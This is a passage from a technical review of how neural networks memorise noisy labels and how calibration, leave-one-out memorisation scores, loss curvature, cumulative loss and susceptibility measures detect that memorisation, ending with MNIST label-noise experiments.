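Training length also affects calibration. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, studied linear classifiers with at least as many effective parameters as training examples and unavoidable noise in the labels. They proved that if training stops at the right moment, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the training set grows. If training continues indefinitely, the classifier fits every label, its calibration error doesn't vanish and its held-out loss grows without limit. Finding the right moment requires information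 unavailable in practice.

A real network may have no single best point at which to stop training. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits the held-out loss into two parts. The calibration error is the part that an ideal adjustment of the finished network's probabilities would remove, and the refinement error is the rest. In an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the two parts reached their lowest values at different epochs. Mukhoti and colleagues found a similar conflict when they chose the epoch with the best calibration, which improved the cross-entropy network's ECE but made its held-out error much higher.

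The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into training steps, also affects calibration. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with several optimisers. One of them, Muon, brought the ECE on the training set close to zero but left the network severely overconfident on held-out images. On the training images, Muon had produced unusually large gaps between the logit of the correct class and the next largest logit.

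### Comparing two networks fairly

Using the same settings for both networks controls for weight decay, label smoothing and the optimiser. One network may still make less progress than the other, since noisy labels can slow training and leave less time for the logits to grow.

Comparing the networks at the same training loss removes much of that difference. With noisy labels, however, a network has to memorise to reach a low loss. Suppose half the labels are wrong and the average training loss is 0.1. If the network doesn't predict an example's given label, it assigns that label a probability of at most 0.5, so the loss on that example is at least 0.69. At most 14% of the examples can have a loss that high, so the network has memorised at least 71% of the wrong labels. The comparison can still show how memorisation affects held-out confidence, but not whether memorisation happened, because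 the chosen training loss already determines that. Differences in held-out calibration, such as the one Muon produced, also remain when the training loss is the same.

Temperature scaling removes the overall scale of the logits. If two networks are perfectly calibrated, the mean height of each curve equals that network's accuracy. When the curves don't cross, the area between them is then the difference in held-out accuracy, which can be measured without confidences. Scaling leaves the refinement error, the part of the loss that reflects how well the network tells the classes apart. Berta and colleagues estimate this error as the held-out loss after temperature scaling. That loss is a better basis for comparing networks than the raw curves.

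The effect of calibration also depends on the labels used to choose T. The ten-class network from the earlier example, which memorises nothing at a noise rate of 50%, has a confidence of 0.5. Calibrating it on clean labels would raise its confidence, which already reaches 0.999 when T is lowered to 0.25, and the low curve caused by label noise would disappear. Calibrating it on equally noisy labels would leave its confidence at 0.5, because half of those labels would match its predictions.

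### Calibration in newer networks

The idea that modern networks are overconfident is based on networks from 2017 and no longer holds in general. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six image networks on ImageNet and found that the three newer designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident. ConvNeXt got 86.2% of the images right with an ECE of 0.094, while an older design, the Vision Transformer, got 81.8% right with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer.

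The newer networks had learned from much larger image collections before training on ImageNet, and their training used more methods, such as weight decay, that discourage overfitting (regularisation). Hekler and colleagues didn't separate the effects of design, data and training method. On four sets of medical images, the type of network mattered more than its generation, and convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers. A flat or low curve from a current network may therefore reflect how its developers trained it.

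The calibration of language models also depends on how they are trained. Mattei and Loureiro cite evidence that these models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training on text, but that later fine-tuning by reinforcement learning can undo this.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Networks can also assign high confidence to inputs that look nothing like the training examples. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* describes ReLU units as a core reason. A ReLU network divides its inputs into a finite number of regions and is linear within each one. An input moved in a straight line away from the training data eventually stays in one region, where the differences between logits usually grow in proportion to the distance. Softmax converts these growing differences into confidence that approaches 1.

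Mukhoti and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A calibrated network should be unsure about all of these photographs. The researchers used the entropy of the predictions to measure uncertainty, and scored each network by how often entropy was higher for a random house number than for a random CIFAR-10 image. Guessing would score 0.5. A 110-layer ResNet trained with cross-entropy scored 0.617, and temperature scaling lowered this to 0.597. A different design, Wide-ResNet, scored 0.968 before scaling and 0.976 after. The networks had trained on the same images, so the training data alone can't explain such differences.

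A temperature chosen on familiar images can worsen calibration on altered ones. Hekler and colleagues applied 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, to ImageNet images at five levels of severity. For EVA, temperature scaling increased the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level and by 0.034 at the fifth. EVA had been underconfident on ordinary images, and corruption tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, so the network's uncorrected confidence was closer to its accuracy on the corrupted images.

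### When overconfidence does indicate overfitting

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, provide the best case for reading confidence as a sign of overfitting. They compared the ECE on the training set with the ECE on held-out samples. Across many networks trained with cross-entropy, they found that the training ECE stayed close to zero and that

|held-out ECE − training ECE| ≤ |held-out error − training error|

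The right-hand side is the generalisation gap, the usual measure of overfitting. If both findings hold, a network with a held-out ECE of 0.15 must have a gap of about 0.15 or more.

Their main experiments used CIFAR-5m, a set of millions of artificial images that resemble those in CIFAR-10, and the task was to tell cars from trucks. Some networks trained on the same 10,000 images for 100 epochs, so they could fit every label. Others trained on new images throughout, so they could not fit individual images by repetition.

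The networks that reused their images were well calibrated at first, even while their held-out error was above 20%. After about 1,000 training steps, their training and held-out errors moved apart and they became overconfident. By the end, the training error and training ECE were near zero, and the held-out ECE was close to the held-out error. This is expected when nearly every confidence is close to 1, since the difference between confidence and accuracy is then the error rate. The networks that kept seeing new images remained well calibrated. The inequality held for several network designs and in a version with ten classes.

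Carrell and colleagues say that neither finding is universal. Morosini and colleagues later saw the training ECE rise and then fall during training, so it isn't always near zero before training ends. In *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, Futami and Nitanda (2025) proved that, for a smoother measure of calibration, the held-out value is at most the training value plus a generalisation term. This supports the general approach but not the specific inequality.

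The inequality also works in only one direction. Temperature scaling can bring the held-out ECE close to zero without changing any prediction, so a well-calibrated network can still have a large generalisation gap. The sign of the miscalibration matters, because an underconfident network can have a high ECE without having memorised anything. At a noise rate of 50%, the network that memorises nothing is perfectly calibrated on its noisy training labels, where it is right half the time. It gets every clean held-out sample right, but its average confidence is still 0.5, which gives it an ECE of 0.5 there. Both sides of the inequality then equal 0.5.

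In Carrell and colleagues' experiments, confidence that is too high for the held-out accuracy points to overfitting. Rabin and colleagues took the opposite sign, a flatter curve, as evidence of memorisation. A network with a flat curve could still be overfitted if its accuracy were even lower than its confidence, but the curve alone can't show this.

A network can memorise its labels without becoming overconfident. Doshi and colleagues' unrestrained networks had memorised wrong answers, yet their training and held-out errors were both close to zero, so the generalisation gap did not reveal the memorisation.

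## Held-out samples: leaving an example out and planting random labels

Retraining a network without an example is a direct test of whether it had memorised that example. This would have exposed the wrong answers that the modular addition networks had memorised, because a network that never trained on a particular mislabelled sum would almost always give the correct answer instead of the planted one.

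### The same example, in and out of the training set

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured memorisation this way, using a definition that Feldman had proposed earlier. For example i, with input xᵢ and given label yᵢ in a training set S, the score is

mem(i) = P(a network trained on S predicts yᵢ for xᵢ) − P(a network trained on S without example i predicts yᵢ for xᵢ)

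The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. In practice, each one is the share of many trained networks that predict the given label. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (Lim, Larson and Leach, 2024) calls them the inclusion and exclusion probabilities. Here are two invented examples.

| Photograph | Inclusion probability | Exclusion probability | Score |
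|---|---|---|---|
| A typical dog, labelled "dog" | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| A dog labelled "frog" | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.93 |

A network can learn the first label from the other training examples, but not the second. If the networks also end up equally confident about both photographs after training on them, the two cases differ only in their exclusion probability.

A held-out sample has only an exclusion probability, because the network never trained on it. The network can't have memorised it, so its confidence on that sample is indirect evidence about the training examples. The sorted curves for code models contain only this indirect evidence.

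A score can be low because both probabilities are high or because both are low. Lim and colleagues trained 1,500 networks on CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators, about 17% of them wrong. For some of the wrong labels, both probabilities were above 0.6, so networks often predicted the wrong label without having trained on that image. Some deer labelled "horse", for example, formed a tight cluster of similar pictures, and a network could learn the mistake from the rest of the cluster. Lim and colleagues then drew wrong labels at random, with the same rates of confusion between classes. Few of these labels had two high probabilities, but many had two low ones, because the networks often failed to fit them even when they were in the training set.

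### Training thousands of networks

Computing the score directly would require training too many networks. Estimating one exclusion probability with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes on the order of 100 networks, so a dataset of 50,000 examples would need about five million. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the examples, so every network helps estimate the score of every example, whether or not it was trained on that example. They trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet.

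With 4,000 networks, each example is in the training set of about 2,800 and missing from about 1,200. For the mislabelled dog in the table, the standard error of the score would be about 0.007. However, the score describes networks trained on less data. On CIFAR-100, these networks averaged 72.3% test accuracy, compared with 75.9% for one trained on the full set. A smaller training set contains fewer examples of a rare kind of image, so such an image may look more memorised than it would be in the full set.

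In CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images had scores above 0.25. Some of the highest-scoring images were mislabelled, but others were ambiguous or just unusual, so a high score doesn't mean the label is wrong. Memorising can also improve test accuracy. Feldman and Zhang looked for training images that strongly affected the prediction for a particular test image of the same class, and found 964 memorised ones. Removing them lowered test accuracy by 2.46 percentage points, about as much as removing 11,000 random images.

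Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut that shows why an example must be left out of the training of every layer. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept everything except its last layer, and trained only a new last layer on each random subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found just 38 images with scores above 0.25. The earlier layers had already trained on the images left out of each subset. They concluded that most memorisation happens before the last layer.

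*Anatomy of a failure* (2026) reduces the computation differently, by scoring only the hardest 5% of training examples. It assumes that the rest are not memorised, or at least that they differ little between the datasets it compares. If CIFAR-100 is typical, this could leave out much of the memorisation, since 36% of its images scored above 0.25.

### The consistency score

Jiang, Talwar and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, used the exclusion probability on its own. Their consistency score is the expected accuracy on an example for networks trained on n other examples from the same source:

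C(x, y) = average over training sets D of size n, without x, of P(a network trained on D predicts y for x)

When networks fit all their training labels, the probability that they predict an example's training label after training on it is 1, so the example's memorisation score is roughly 1 − C, where C is its consistency score. When networks don't fit all the labels, the consistency score can't be used to distinguish a memorised example from one they never fitted.

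The score depends on n, so Jiang and colleagues varied the training set's size from 10% to 90% of the data and trained about 2,000 networks at each size. Most CIFAR-10 images became easier to predict as the training set grew. A few became harder, and their scores fell below the 10% that guessing would give. Jiang and colleagues suspect that these images resemble another class, so more data pulls the prediction further towards the wrong class.

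They then looked for a measure from a single training run that would rank examples in the same order as the consistency score. The best measure was the probability the network assigned to a training example's given label, averaged from the start of training. Its rank correlation with the consistency score reached about 0.9, even though the score is based on networks that were not trained on the example. Confidence, averaged in the same way, did only slightly worse.

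This result favours confidence, but it comes from ordinary datasets in which most labels are right. With many planted errors, confidence and the given-label probability can differ for much of training. When Jiang and colleagues gave random labels to 25% of CIFAR-10, they ranked the images only by measures that use the given label. For two of these measures, more than 95% of the images in the lowest-ranked quarter had random labels.

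### A high correlation can hide a change

In *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) tested whether such substitutes also show how memorisation changes with network size. They estimated Feldman's score for networks of the same family with 8 to 110 layers, using 400 random subsets for each network.

On CIFAR-100, the average score rose up to 20 layers and then fell slightly, because the exclusion probability kept rising after the inclusion probability had nearly reached 1. But the scores of individual images moved in opposite directions, so in larger networks more images had scores near 0 and more had scores near 1. The images with rising scores were often ambiguous or mislabelled.

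| Change in score as networks get larger | Share of images, ignoring changes under 0.1 | Share of images, ignoring changes under 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly constant | 39.5% | 24.3% |
| Rising | 29.8% | 17.5% |
| Rising, then falling | 18.7% | 31.6% |
| Falling | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Other | 1.6% | 12.1% |

The shares depend heavily on the threshold. With 400 subsets, only about 120 networks leave out any given image, so the exclusion probability has a standard error of up to 0.046. Many changes of 0.05 could therefore be due to chance. The growth of both peaks is firmer evidence, since Lukasik and colleagues found it in several datasets and in a second family of networks.

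The averaged given-label probability instead had a single peak, with most images near the top of the range. Prediction depth, the layer from which a network's prediction stops changing, also had a very different distribution from the memorisation score.

A rank correlation of 0.9 between a substitute measure and memorisation scores doesn't show that their values are distributed alike. Suppose four images have memorisation scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.98 and 0.99, and a substitute gives them 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The rank correlation is perfect, but the substitute's values rise evenly while the scores fall into two groups. A measure like this can pick out the most memorised images in one network and still be useless for deciding which of two networks has memorised more. Sorted confidence curves are meant for comparing networks in this way.

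### Loss curvature

The best evidence for measures that need little compute comes from methods that record more than the final prediction. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, 2023) measures how sharply the loss curves around each training image. To fit a mislabelled image surrounded by correctly labelled ones, a network has to bend its decision boundary around that image, so a small change to its pixels can change the loss a lot.

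They moved every pixel up or down by a tiny amount h, at random, and compared the gradient of the loss before and after:

curvature(x) = average over epochs and random patterns v of ‖∇ₓL(x + hv) − ∇ₓL(x)‖²

Here L is the loss on the given label, ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and each entry of v is +1 or −1. Ten random patterns per image were enough, and the method needs one training run instead of thousands.

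To test it, they mislabelled between 1% and 10% of the images in three datasets, then ranked all the images by curvature and, for comparison, by low confidence. The table gives the AUROC.

| Dataset | Mislabelled | Low confidence | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | 10% | 0.961 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.842 | 0.974 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.815 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 0.850 | 0.909 |
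| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 0.834 | 0.843 |

Curvature was better every time, though barely on CIFAR-100 with 10% of the labels wrong. Confident Learning, an existing method, uses cross-validation to get each example's probabilities from networks that weren't trained on it. It slightly outperformed curvature on both CIFAR datasets at 10%, with 0.934 and 0.846.

Garg and colleagues also compared curvature with Feldman and Zhang's published memorisation scores. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional, was 0.82 on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. However, lists of positive numbers tend to have a high cosine similarity even when they are unrelated. For two lists of random numbers between 0 and 1, it is about 0.75. Memorisation scores are less evenly spread, so their baseline would be different, but without it we can't tell how much of the 0.82 reflects agreement about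 particular images. For the 5,000 most memorised images in CIFAR-100, the similarity was 0.90. If those images all have scores close to 1, that figure mostly reflects how evenly curvature is spread among them.

Curvature also depends on the scale of the logits. On CIFAR-100 it rose until the network began to overfit, at around epoch 20, and then fell. By then the network was fitting the training images and growing more confident in them. When the softmax probability is close to 1, small changes in the pixels hardly affect the loss. The curvature of a memorised image can therefore be low at the end of training, which is why Garg and colleagues averaged it over all epochs.

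### Cumulative loss

Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, proposed an even simpler measure, the sum of an example's losses over the whole of training:

CSL(x) = ℓ₀(x) + ℓ₁(x) + … + ℓ_{T−1}(x)

Here ℓₜ(x) is the loss on the example at step t. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) divides the sum by the number of measurements to get an average. With cross-entropy, this is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the given label, so it is closely related to Jiang and colleagues' best measure. The logarithm gives more weight to steps where p was very low.

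Summing an example's losses over the training epochs can separate examples that end with the same probability. Suppose a typical dog image has losses of 2.30, 0.10, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02 over five epochs, and a mislabelled one has 2.30, 2.30, 1.60, 0.70 and 0.02. The network ends up assigning a probability of 0.98 to the given label of each image, but the losses sum to 2.46 for the typical image and 6.92 for the mislabelled one.

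Ravikumar and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions about training, that the average memorisation score of a group of examples is at most a constant times their average learning time, plus a small term for how much one example can affect the network. They also proved that cumulative loss puts an upper limit on learning time, so a group with low cumulative loss can't be heavily memorised on average. High cumulative loss, however, doesn't imply heavy memorisation. An example the network never fits has a very high cumulative loss and a memorisation score near zero, like many of the randomly relabelled images in Lim and colleagues' experiment.

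The method adds almost no computation to training. Ravikumar and colleagues report that it takes about a fourteenth of the computation of curvature and four orders of magnitude less than Feldman and Zhang's method, and that its scores have very high cosine similarity with Feldman and Zhang's. In a later paper, *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, the same group sums the gradient of the loss with respect to the input instead, and stops training when the size of the weights peaks. They report that this is another ten times faster.

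These measures are well suited to finding suspicious examples within one training run. But Lukasik and colleagues' objection still applies, because agreement with scores from one kind of network doesn't show whether a measure rises and falls with memorisation as the network changes.

### Teaching the network a random label

Another approach is to give a network new wrong labels and measure how quickly it fits them. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022) compared two networks of the same design. One had trained on clean CIFAR-10 labels and had a test accuracy of 95.36%. The other had trained with 50% label noise and had a test accuracy of 58.35%. They then trained both on a single photograph of a deer labelled "cat". The network trained on noisy labels switched its prediction to "cat" after two steps, while the other took 99.

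To follow this during ordinary training, they used a batch of images with random labels, drawn independently of the labels in the dataset. The images can be new or come from the training set with their labels removed. After each epoch, the procedure is as follows:

1. Measure the network's loss on the randomly labelled batch.
2. Make a copy of the network and train the copy for one step on that batch.
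3. Measure the copy's loss on the same batch and subtract it from the original loss.
4. Discard the copy and continue the normal training.
5. Average the differences over all the epochs so far.

They call the result susceptibility:

ζ(t) = (1/t) · Σ (loss before the extra step − loss after it)

Measuring susceptibility doesn't require knowing which training labels are wrong, but Forouzesh and colleagues checked the measure on datasets where they had that information. Across many kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise, the correlation between susceptibility and the memorised fraction was 0.884.

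Low susceptibility isn't enough to identify a good network, because a network that always gives the same answer may also resist new labels. The selection therefore also requires high training accuracy. The table compares the selected networks with others that had high training accuracy but were more susceptible. The cutoff between low and high is the average for each dataset.

| Training data | Test accuracy, low susceptibility | Test accuracy, high susceptibility |
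|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% label noise | 76.0% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10N, labelled by people | 87.2% | 85.4% |
| Animal-10N, labelled through search engines | 96.4% | 92.5% |
| Clothing-1M, labelled from accompanying text | 61.8% | 57.9% |

The last three datasets contain real mistakes, so the method doesn't depend on planted noise. But Forouzesh and colleagues didn't know which training labels in these datasets were wrong, so they could check the method only by test accuracy. This is an imperfect check, because in other experiments, with only 10% label noise, they found networks that had memorised every wrong label and still had high test accuracy.

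Susceptibility measures how easily a network would fit new random labels, not how many it has already memorised. The two were correlated in these experiments, but they may not always be. The result also depends on the size of the extra training step. Forouzesh and colleagues noticed that a single difference is not very informative late in training, when steps are often tiny, which is partly why they average over the whole run. Because susceptibility describes the network as a whole, it can't identify which examples the network has memorised.

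### Validation sets that resemble the training set

In *Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Chaibub Neto (2018) tried to detect memorisation in networks trained on real labels. He copied every training image and shuffled 5% or 10% of the pixels in each copy. He calls the copies a shared-structure validation set because each keeps many incidental details of its original.

Chaibub Neto trained a network as usual and recorded the activity of its last hidden layer for the original images and for the copies. He then randomly shuffled the labels and trained a separate, simpler classifier (a random forest) to predict the shuffled labels from the activity for the originals. He tested that classifier on the copies, using the same shuffled labels. Shuffled labels have no connection with what the images show, so if the classifier still does better than chance, the last hidden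 layer must contain details that identify individual images. He repeated this with 100 random shuffles and compared the results with those for the real labels.

He tested small networks on 2,000 pictures of pullovers and coats. All of them had learned to tell the two apart, and their hidden layers also identified individual images. In most networks, this identification of individual images grew over the first few hundred epochs and then declined. Dropout reduced it, and so did extra layers in the plain networks. The networks with image filters showed more of it than the plain ones, yet were more accurate on new images.

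Chaibub Neto cautions that the amount of memorisation this method finds depends on how many pixels are shuffled, so it is only suitable for comparing networks. A more serious problem is that a layer with random weights would also pass on many details of each image, so finding them doesn't prove that the network stored them during training or uses them to predict labels. Feldman's score tests this directly by checking whether the prediction changes when the example is removed from the training set.

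### Four conditions for a held-out set

All comparisons with held-out samples rely on the held-out set being suitable, and there are four common ways for it not to be.

The held-out sample should come from the same source as the training data. If a code model trains on phone apps and its held-out programs come from database software, it may be less confident on them only because database programmers name things differently. Random subsets avoid this, because chance alone decides whether an example is included. Planting label noise in the training set and testing on clean labels deliberately makes the two sets differ, which can lower confidence even without memorisation.

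**The held-out sample should contain no copies of training examples.** Feldman and Zhang found that when a training image had a very strong effect on a test image, the two were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. CIFAR-100 contains many such pairs. Copies are a particular problem in code from public repositories. If a held-out program matches a mislabelled training program, the network could give it the same wrong label with high confidence because it memorised the training program.

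Duplicates also lower Feldman's score for memorised examples. Suppose a training example has one exact copy with the same label, and each network trains on a random 70% of the data. About 70% of the networks trained without the example still train on its copy. If the copy is enough to produce the label, the exclusion probability is at least 0.7 and the score is at most 0.3, even if the network could not have predicted the label from other examples. With three copies, the score is at most about 0.03.

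In Garg and colleagues' experiment without weight decay, 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 images with the highest curvature belonged to pairs of identical images with different labels, such as the same picture labelled "girl" and "baby". They note that Feldman and Zhang's scores had not revealed these pairs, and suggest that the thousands of networks used to compute the scores hadn't trained for long enough to memorise them. The scores may also have missed the pairs because a network can't give two labels to identical images, so it gets at most one right when both are in the training set. At 70% inclusion, this limits the average score for a pair to 0.65, well below the top of the ranking.

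**The held-out labels should be correct.** Garg and colleagues cite work by Northcutt and others that found label errors in many common test sets. Measuring confidence doesn't require labels, but measuring accuracy and calibration does. Suppose 5% of the test labels are wrong, and a network gives the true class every time with a confidence of 0.99. Its measured accuracy is 95%, so it looks overconfident by 0.04 although it made no mistakes. If the same annotators labelled both the training and test sets, a network that has learned their habitual errors can increase its measured accuracy by repeating them.

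**Nobody should have used the held-out samples to choose the network.** Suppose 20 networks each have a true accuracy of 90%, and a researcher picks the one that does best on 1,000 held-out samples. If their scores varied independently, the winner would score about 91.8% on average. Choosing the training length or the temperature on the same samples causes a similar bias. Garg and colleagues' comparison has this problem too, because they chose the size of the pixel change h that made their scores agree best with Feldman and Zhang's, then used that agreement as evidence for their method. They tuned very little else, so the effect is probably small.

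A held-out set that meets all four conditions can still fail to reveal memorisation. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) studied image-generating networks and defined memorisation as the change in the log-odds of generating a training image when that image is removed from the training set. The networks reproduced more of their training images as training went on, but the loss on held-out images was not enough to detect this.

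### Text in language models

Language models assign a probability to each possible next token, so researchers can ask how probable a passage is for models that trained on it and for models that didn't. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) gives the usual definition of this "counterfactual memorisation":

mem(x) = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

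Performance can be the accuracy of the predicted tokens or the probability of the text. A model may give "Paris" a probability of 0.98 after "The capital of France is", but it would do nearly as well without having trained on that sentence, because many others contain the same fact. But a model that has never seen a particular random seven-digit telephone number can do no better than 0.1 per digit, or one in ten million for the whole number. If training on the number raises the probability of each digit to 0.98, the probability of the whole number rises to 0.87, and almost all of that is due to memorisation.

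Training many large language models to estimate these averages is usually too expensive. *TRAP* (2026) shows that a single pair of models can be enough for an unbiased estimate, provided that the target model's half of the text is chosen at random and both models train in the same way on the same kind of data. Whatever a model can learn about the passage from other text then cancels out on average. The estimate is still noisy, because it depends on how the text was divided and on the randomness of training. A reference model trained on unrelated text wouldn't work, because the target might do better just from having learned the subject or the format.

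The comparison can also be made at each epoch. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) used an artificial language, from which any number of new strings could be generated. To measure counterfactual memorisation, it compared the loss on a training string with the current loss on unseen strings of similar frequency. Its stricter measure, contextual memorisation, used the lowest loss on unseen strings at any point in training.

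The choice between the counterfactual and contextual measures matters because held-out loss often rises late in training. Suppose the loss on a training string is 1.7, and the loss on comparable unseen strings has risen from a low of 1.5 to 2.0. The counterfactual measure counts the string as memorised because 1.7 is below the current unseen loss of 2.0. The contextual measure doesn't, because 1.7 is above the earlier low of 1.5. Part of the gap between 1.7 and 2.0 comes from the model getting worse at new text.

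Other researchers look at the text a model produces instead of its probabilities. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Memorization Dynamics in Pythia Models from Instance-Level Insights*, studied Pythia, a family of eight language models trained on the same text in the same order. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a training passage and compared its next 32 with the original. When they counted a passage as memorised if more than half of the original's tokens appeared anywhere in the output, the rate was 19% to 22% for every size of model. When they required matching runs of five tokens, the rate was about 3% for a model with 6.9 billion parameters and below 1% for one with 160 million. Common words can match by chance in any order, so the stricter count is better evidence. Neither count includes a comparison with models that had not trained on the passage, so a predictable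 passage can be counted as memorised.

Memorising text may depend on patterns. Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, trained language models for several epochs on mixtures of data. The models memorised each kind of data in a separate burst, and in a consistent order. Easily learned patterns tended to help on new data too, but more complex ones didn't. Where the data had little or no pattern, larger models sometimes began to memorise later than smaller ones.

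## Handwritten digits: testing confidence as a detector of memorised labels

Leaving examples out and retraining takes a lot of computation. An experimenter who has planted wrong labels can instead count how many of them a single network predicts, and can check directly whether confidence separates the mislabelled examples from the others. Baygorrea and Gomes ran this test on networks that read MNIST digits.

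### The networks and the hypotheses

All the networks had two hidden layers of 512 ReLU units and 669,706 parameters, about 11 per training image. The main runs used no dropout or weight decay. Each network trained for 200 epochs with the Adam optimiser.

Baygorrea and Gomes did 89 main runs. Sixty had symmetric noise, ten at each rate from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. In another 20, the labels had nothing to do with the images, because they either redrew every label from all ten digits (ten runs) or shuffled the labels among the images (ten runs). The last nine runs, all at 40% noise, paired each of three sets of wrong labels with each of three sets of starting weights.

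Before the main runs, the researchers wrote down ten hypotheses and a pass mark for each. Five passed and four failed. They couldn't test the remaining one as planned, because it required networks that had fitted 99.9% of their noisy labels and none had. They didn't register the hypotheses publicly, and they admit that some pass marks were too easy and others almost impossible, so the individual results matter more than the number of passes.

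### Forty per cent noise, epoch by epoch

At a noise rate of 40%, the networks read 96% of the mislabelled digits correctly after five epochs, but by epoch 200 they had memorised 98% of the wrong labels. At epoch 5, their accuracy against the given labels was 59%, close to the 60% they would get by reading every digit correctly.

The other noise rates followed a similar course. The table gives averages over ten runs, with test accuracy scored against clean labels.

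| Noise rate | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best | 10% memorised | 50% memorised | 90% memorised | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 11.0 | 18.2 | 44.2 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 12.0 | 20.1 | 44.5 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 11.8 | 20.9 | 49.8 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 71.8 | 20.0% |

Final test accuracy was close to the share of correct training labels, particularly at the higher noise rates. Nakkiran and Bansal found the same with photographs, where networks that fit wrong labels make errors on new images at roughly the rate at which wrong labels were added to the training set. A network that had only learned to read digits would have kept its best test accuracy.

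### What a prediction reveals about the given label

The memorised fraction counts exact matches with the wrong label. Baygorrea and Gomes also measured memorisation as information. If you know that an image shows a 3, the network's prediction may still help you guess which label the dataset gives it. With H for entropy, the uncertainty that remains, the normalised memorisation term is

[H(given label | true class) − H(given label | true class, prediction)] / H(given label | true class)

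At a noise rate of 40%, 60% of the 3s have the label "3" and about 4.4% have each of the other nine labels, which gives an entropy of 1.55. If the network predicts "3" for all of them, its predictions give no information about the labels and the term is 0. If it predicts every given label, no uncertainty remains and the term is 1. A network that predicts half of the wrong labels and reads the other digits correctly scores 0.43, so values between 0 and 1 are not fractions of examples.

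On the training set, the term reached 0.86 to 0.94 by epoch 200, depending on the noise rate. This version of the term treats the prediction as a random draw from the network's probabilities, so it is lower when the network predicts a memorised label with less than full confidence. At a noise rate of 80%, the memorised fraction passed one half at epoch 23, but the term didn't reach 0.5 until epoch 48. A second version uses only the predicted class, so confidence and temperature don't affect it. It reached 0.5 at epoch 34.

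In principle, the term can detect memorisation that the memorised fraction misses. A network could predict "5" for every image of a 3 labelled "4", "6" for every image of a 3 labelled "5", and so on, always choosing the next wrong digit. It would never predict the given wrong label, so its memorised fraction would be 0, but its predictions would identify every label, so the term would be 1. The real networks did not behave this way. Baygorrea and Gomes used Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, to calculate the lowest value of the term compatible with the training accuracies. While the networks were memorising, the measured values were only about 0.03 to 0.05 above this minimum, so the term added little to a count of the predictions that matched the given labels.

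### Fresh wrong labels for held-out digits

To check the measure, Baygorrea and Gomes drew new wrong labels for the MNIST test images after training, using the same procedure and noise rate. The network had never trained on these images or labels, so its predictions couldn't reveal which wrong label each digit would get. With symmetric noise, the term was between 0.014 and 0.031 at epoch 200.

The term wasn't exactly zero because a limited sample always contains some accidental matches between predictions and labels. Baygorrea and Gomes estimated the effect of these matches by shuffling the noisy labels among digits of the same true class and recalculating the term. After they subtracted the average of the shuffled results, the term stayed within 0.0034 of zero at every epoch of every run.

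This only tests the calculation, because no network can predict labels drawn at random after training. If the labels were human mistakes instead, the held-out value could be well above zero without memorisation, because a network can learn that people often read a badly written 4 as a 9.

The held-out result also shows that a held-out confidence curve doesn't measure how much the predictions reveal about the labels. The networks' predictions revealed most of the information in the wrong labels of the training digits but essentially none about the labels of new digits, however confident the predictions were.

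### Matches by chance

A network can predict a digit's wrong label without having memorised it. If it misreads 2% of all 3s as 8s, it will predict "8" for about 2% of the 3s labelled "8", even if their labels had no influence on it. Baygorrea and Gomes averaged these rates over all the mislabelled digits to get a chance level, then corrected the memorised fraction:

corrected fraction = (memorised fraction − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

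With symmetric noise up to 80%, the chance level after one epoch was at most 2.1%, so the correction changed little. At 100% noise, the chance level was 11.2%, about one in nine, because the networks had learned to avoid the true digit and spread their predictions over the other nine. The uncorrected fraction was 12.1%, so the networks appeared to have memorised a tenth of their labels within the first epoch. The corrected fraction was about 1%, and it didn't reach a tenth until around epoch 10.

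### Detecting the mislabelled digits

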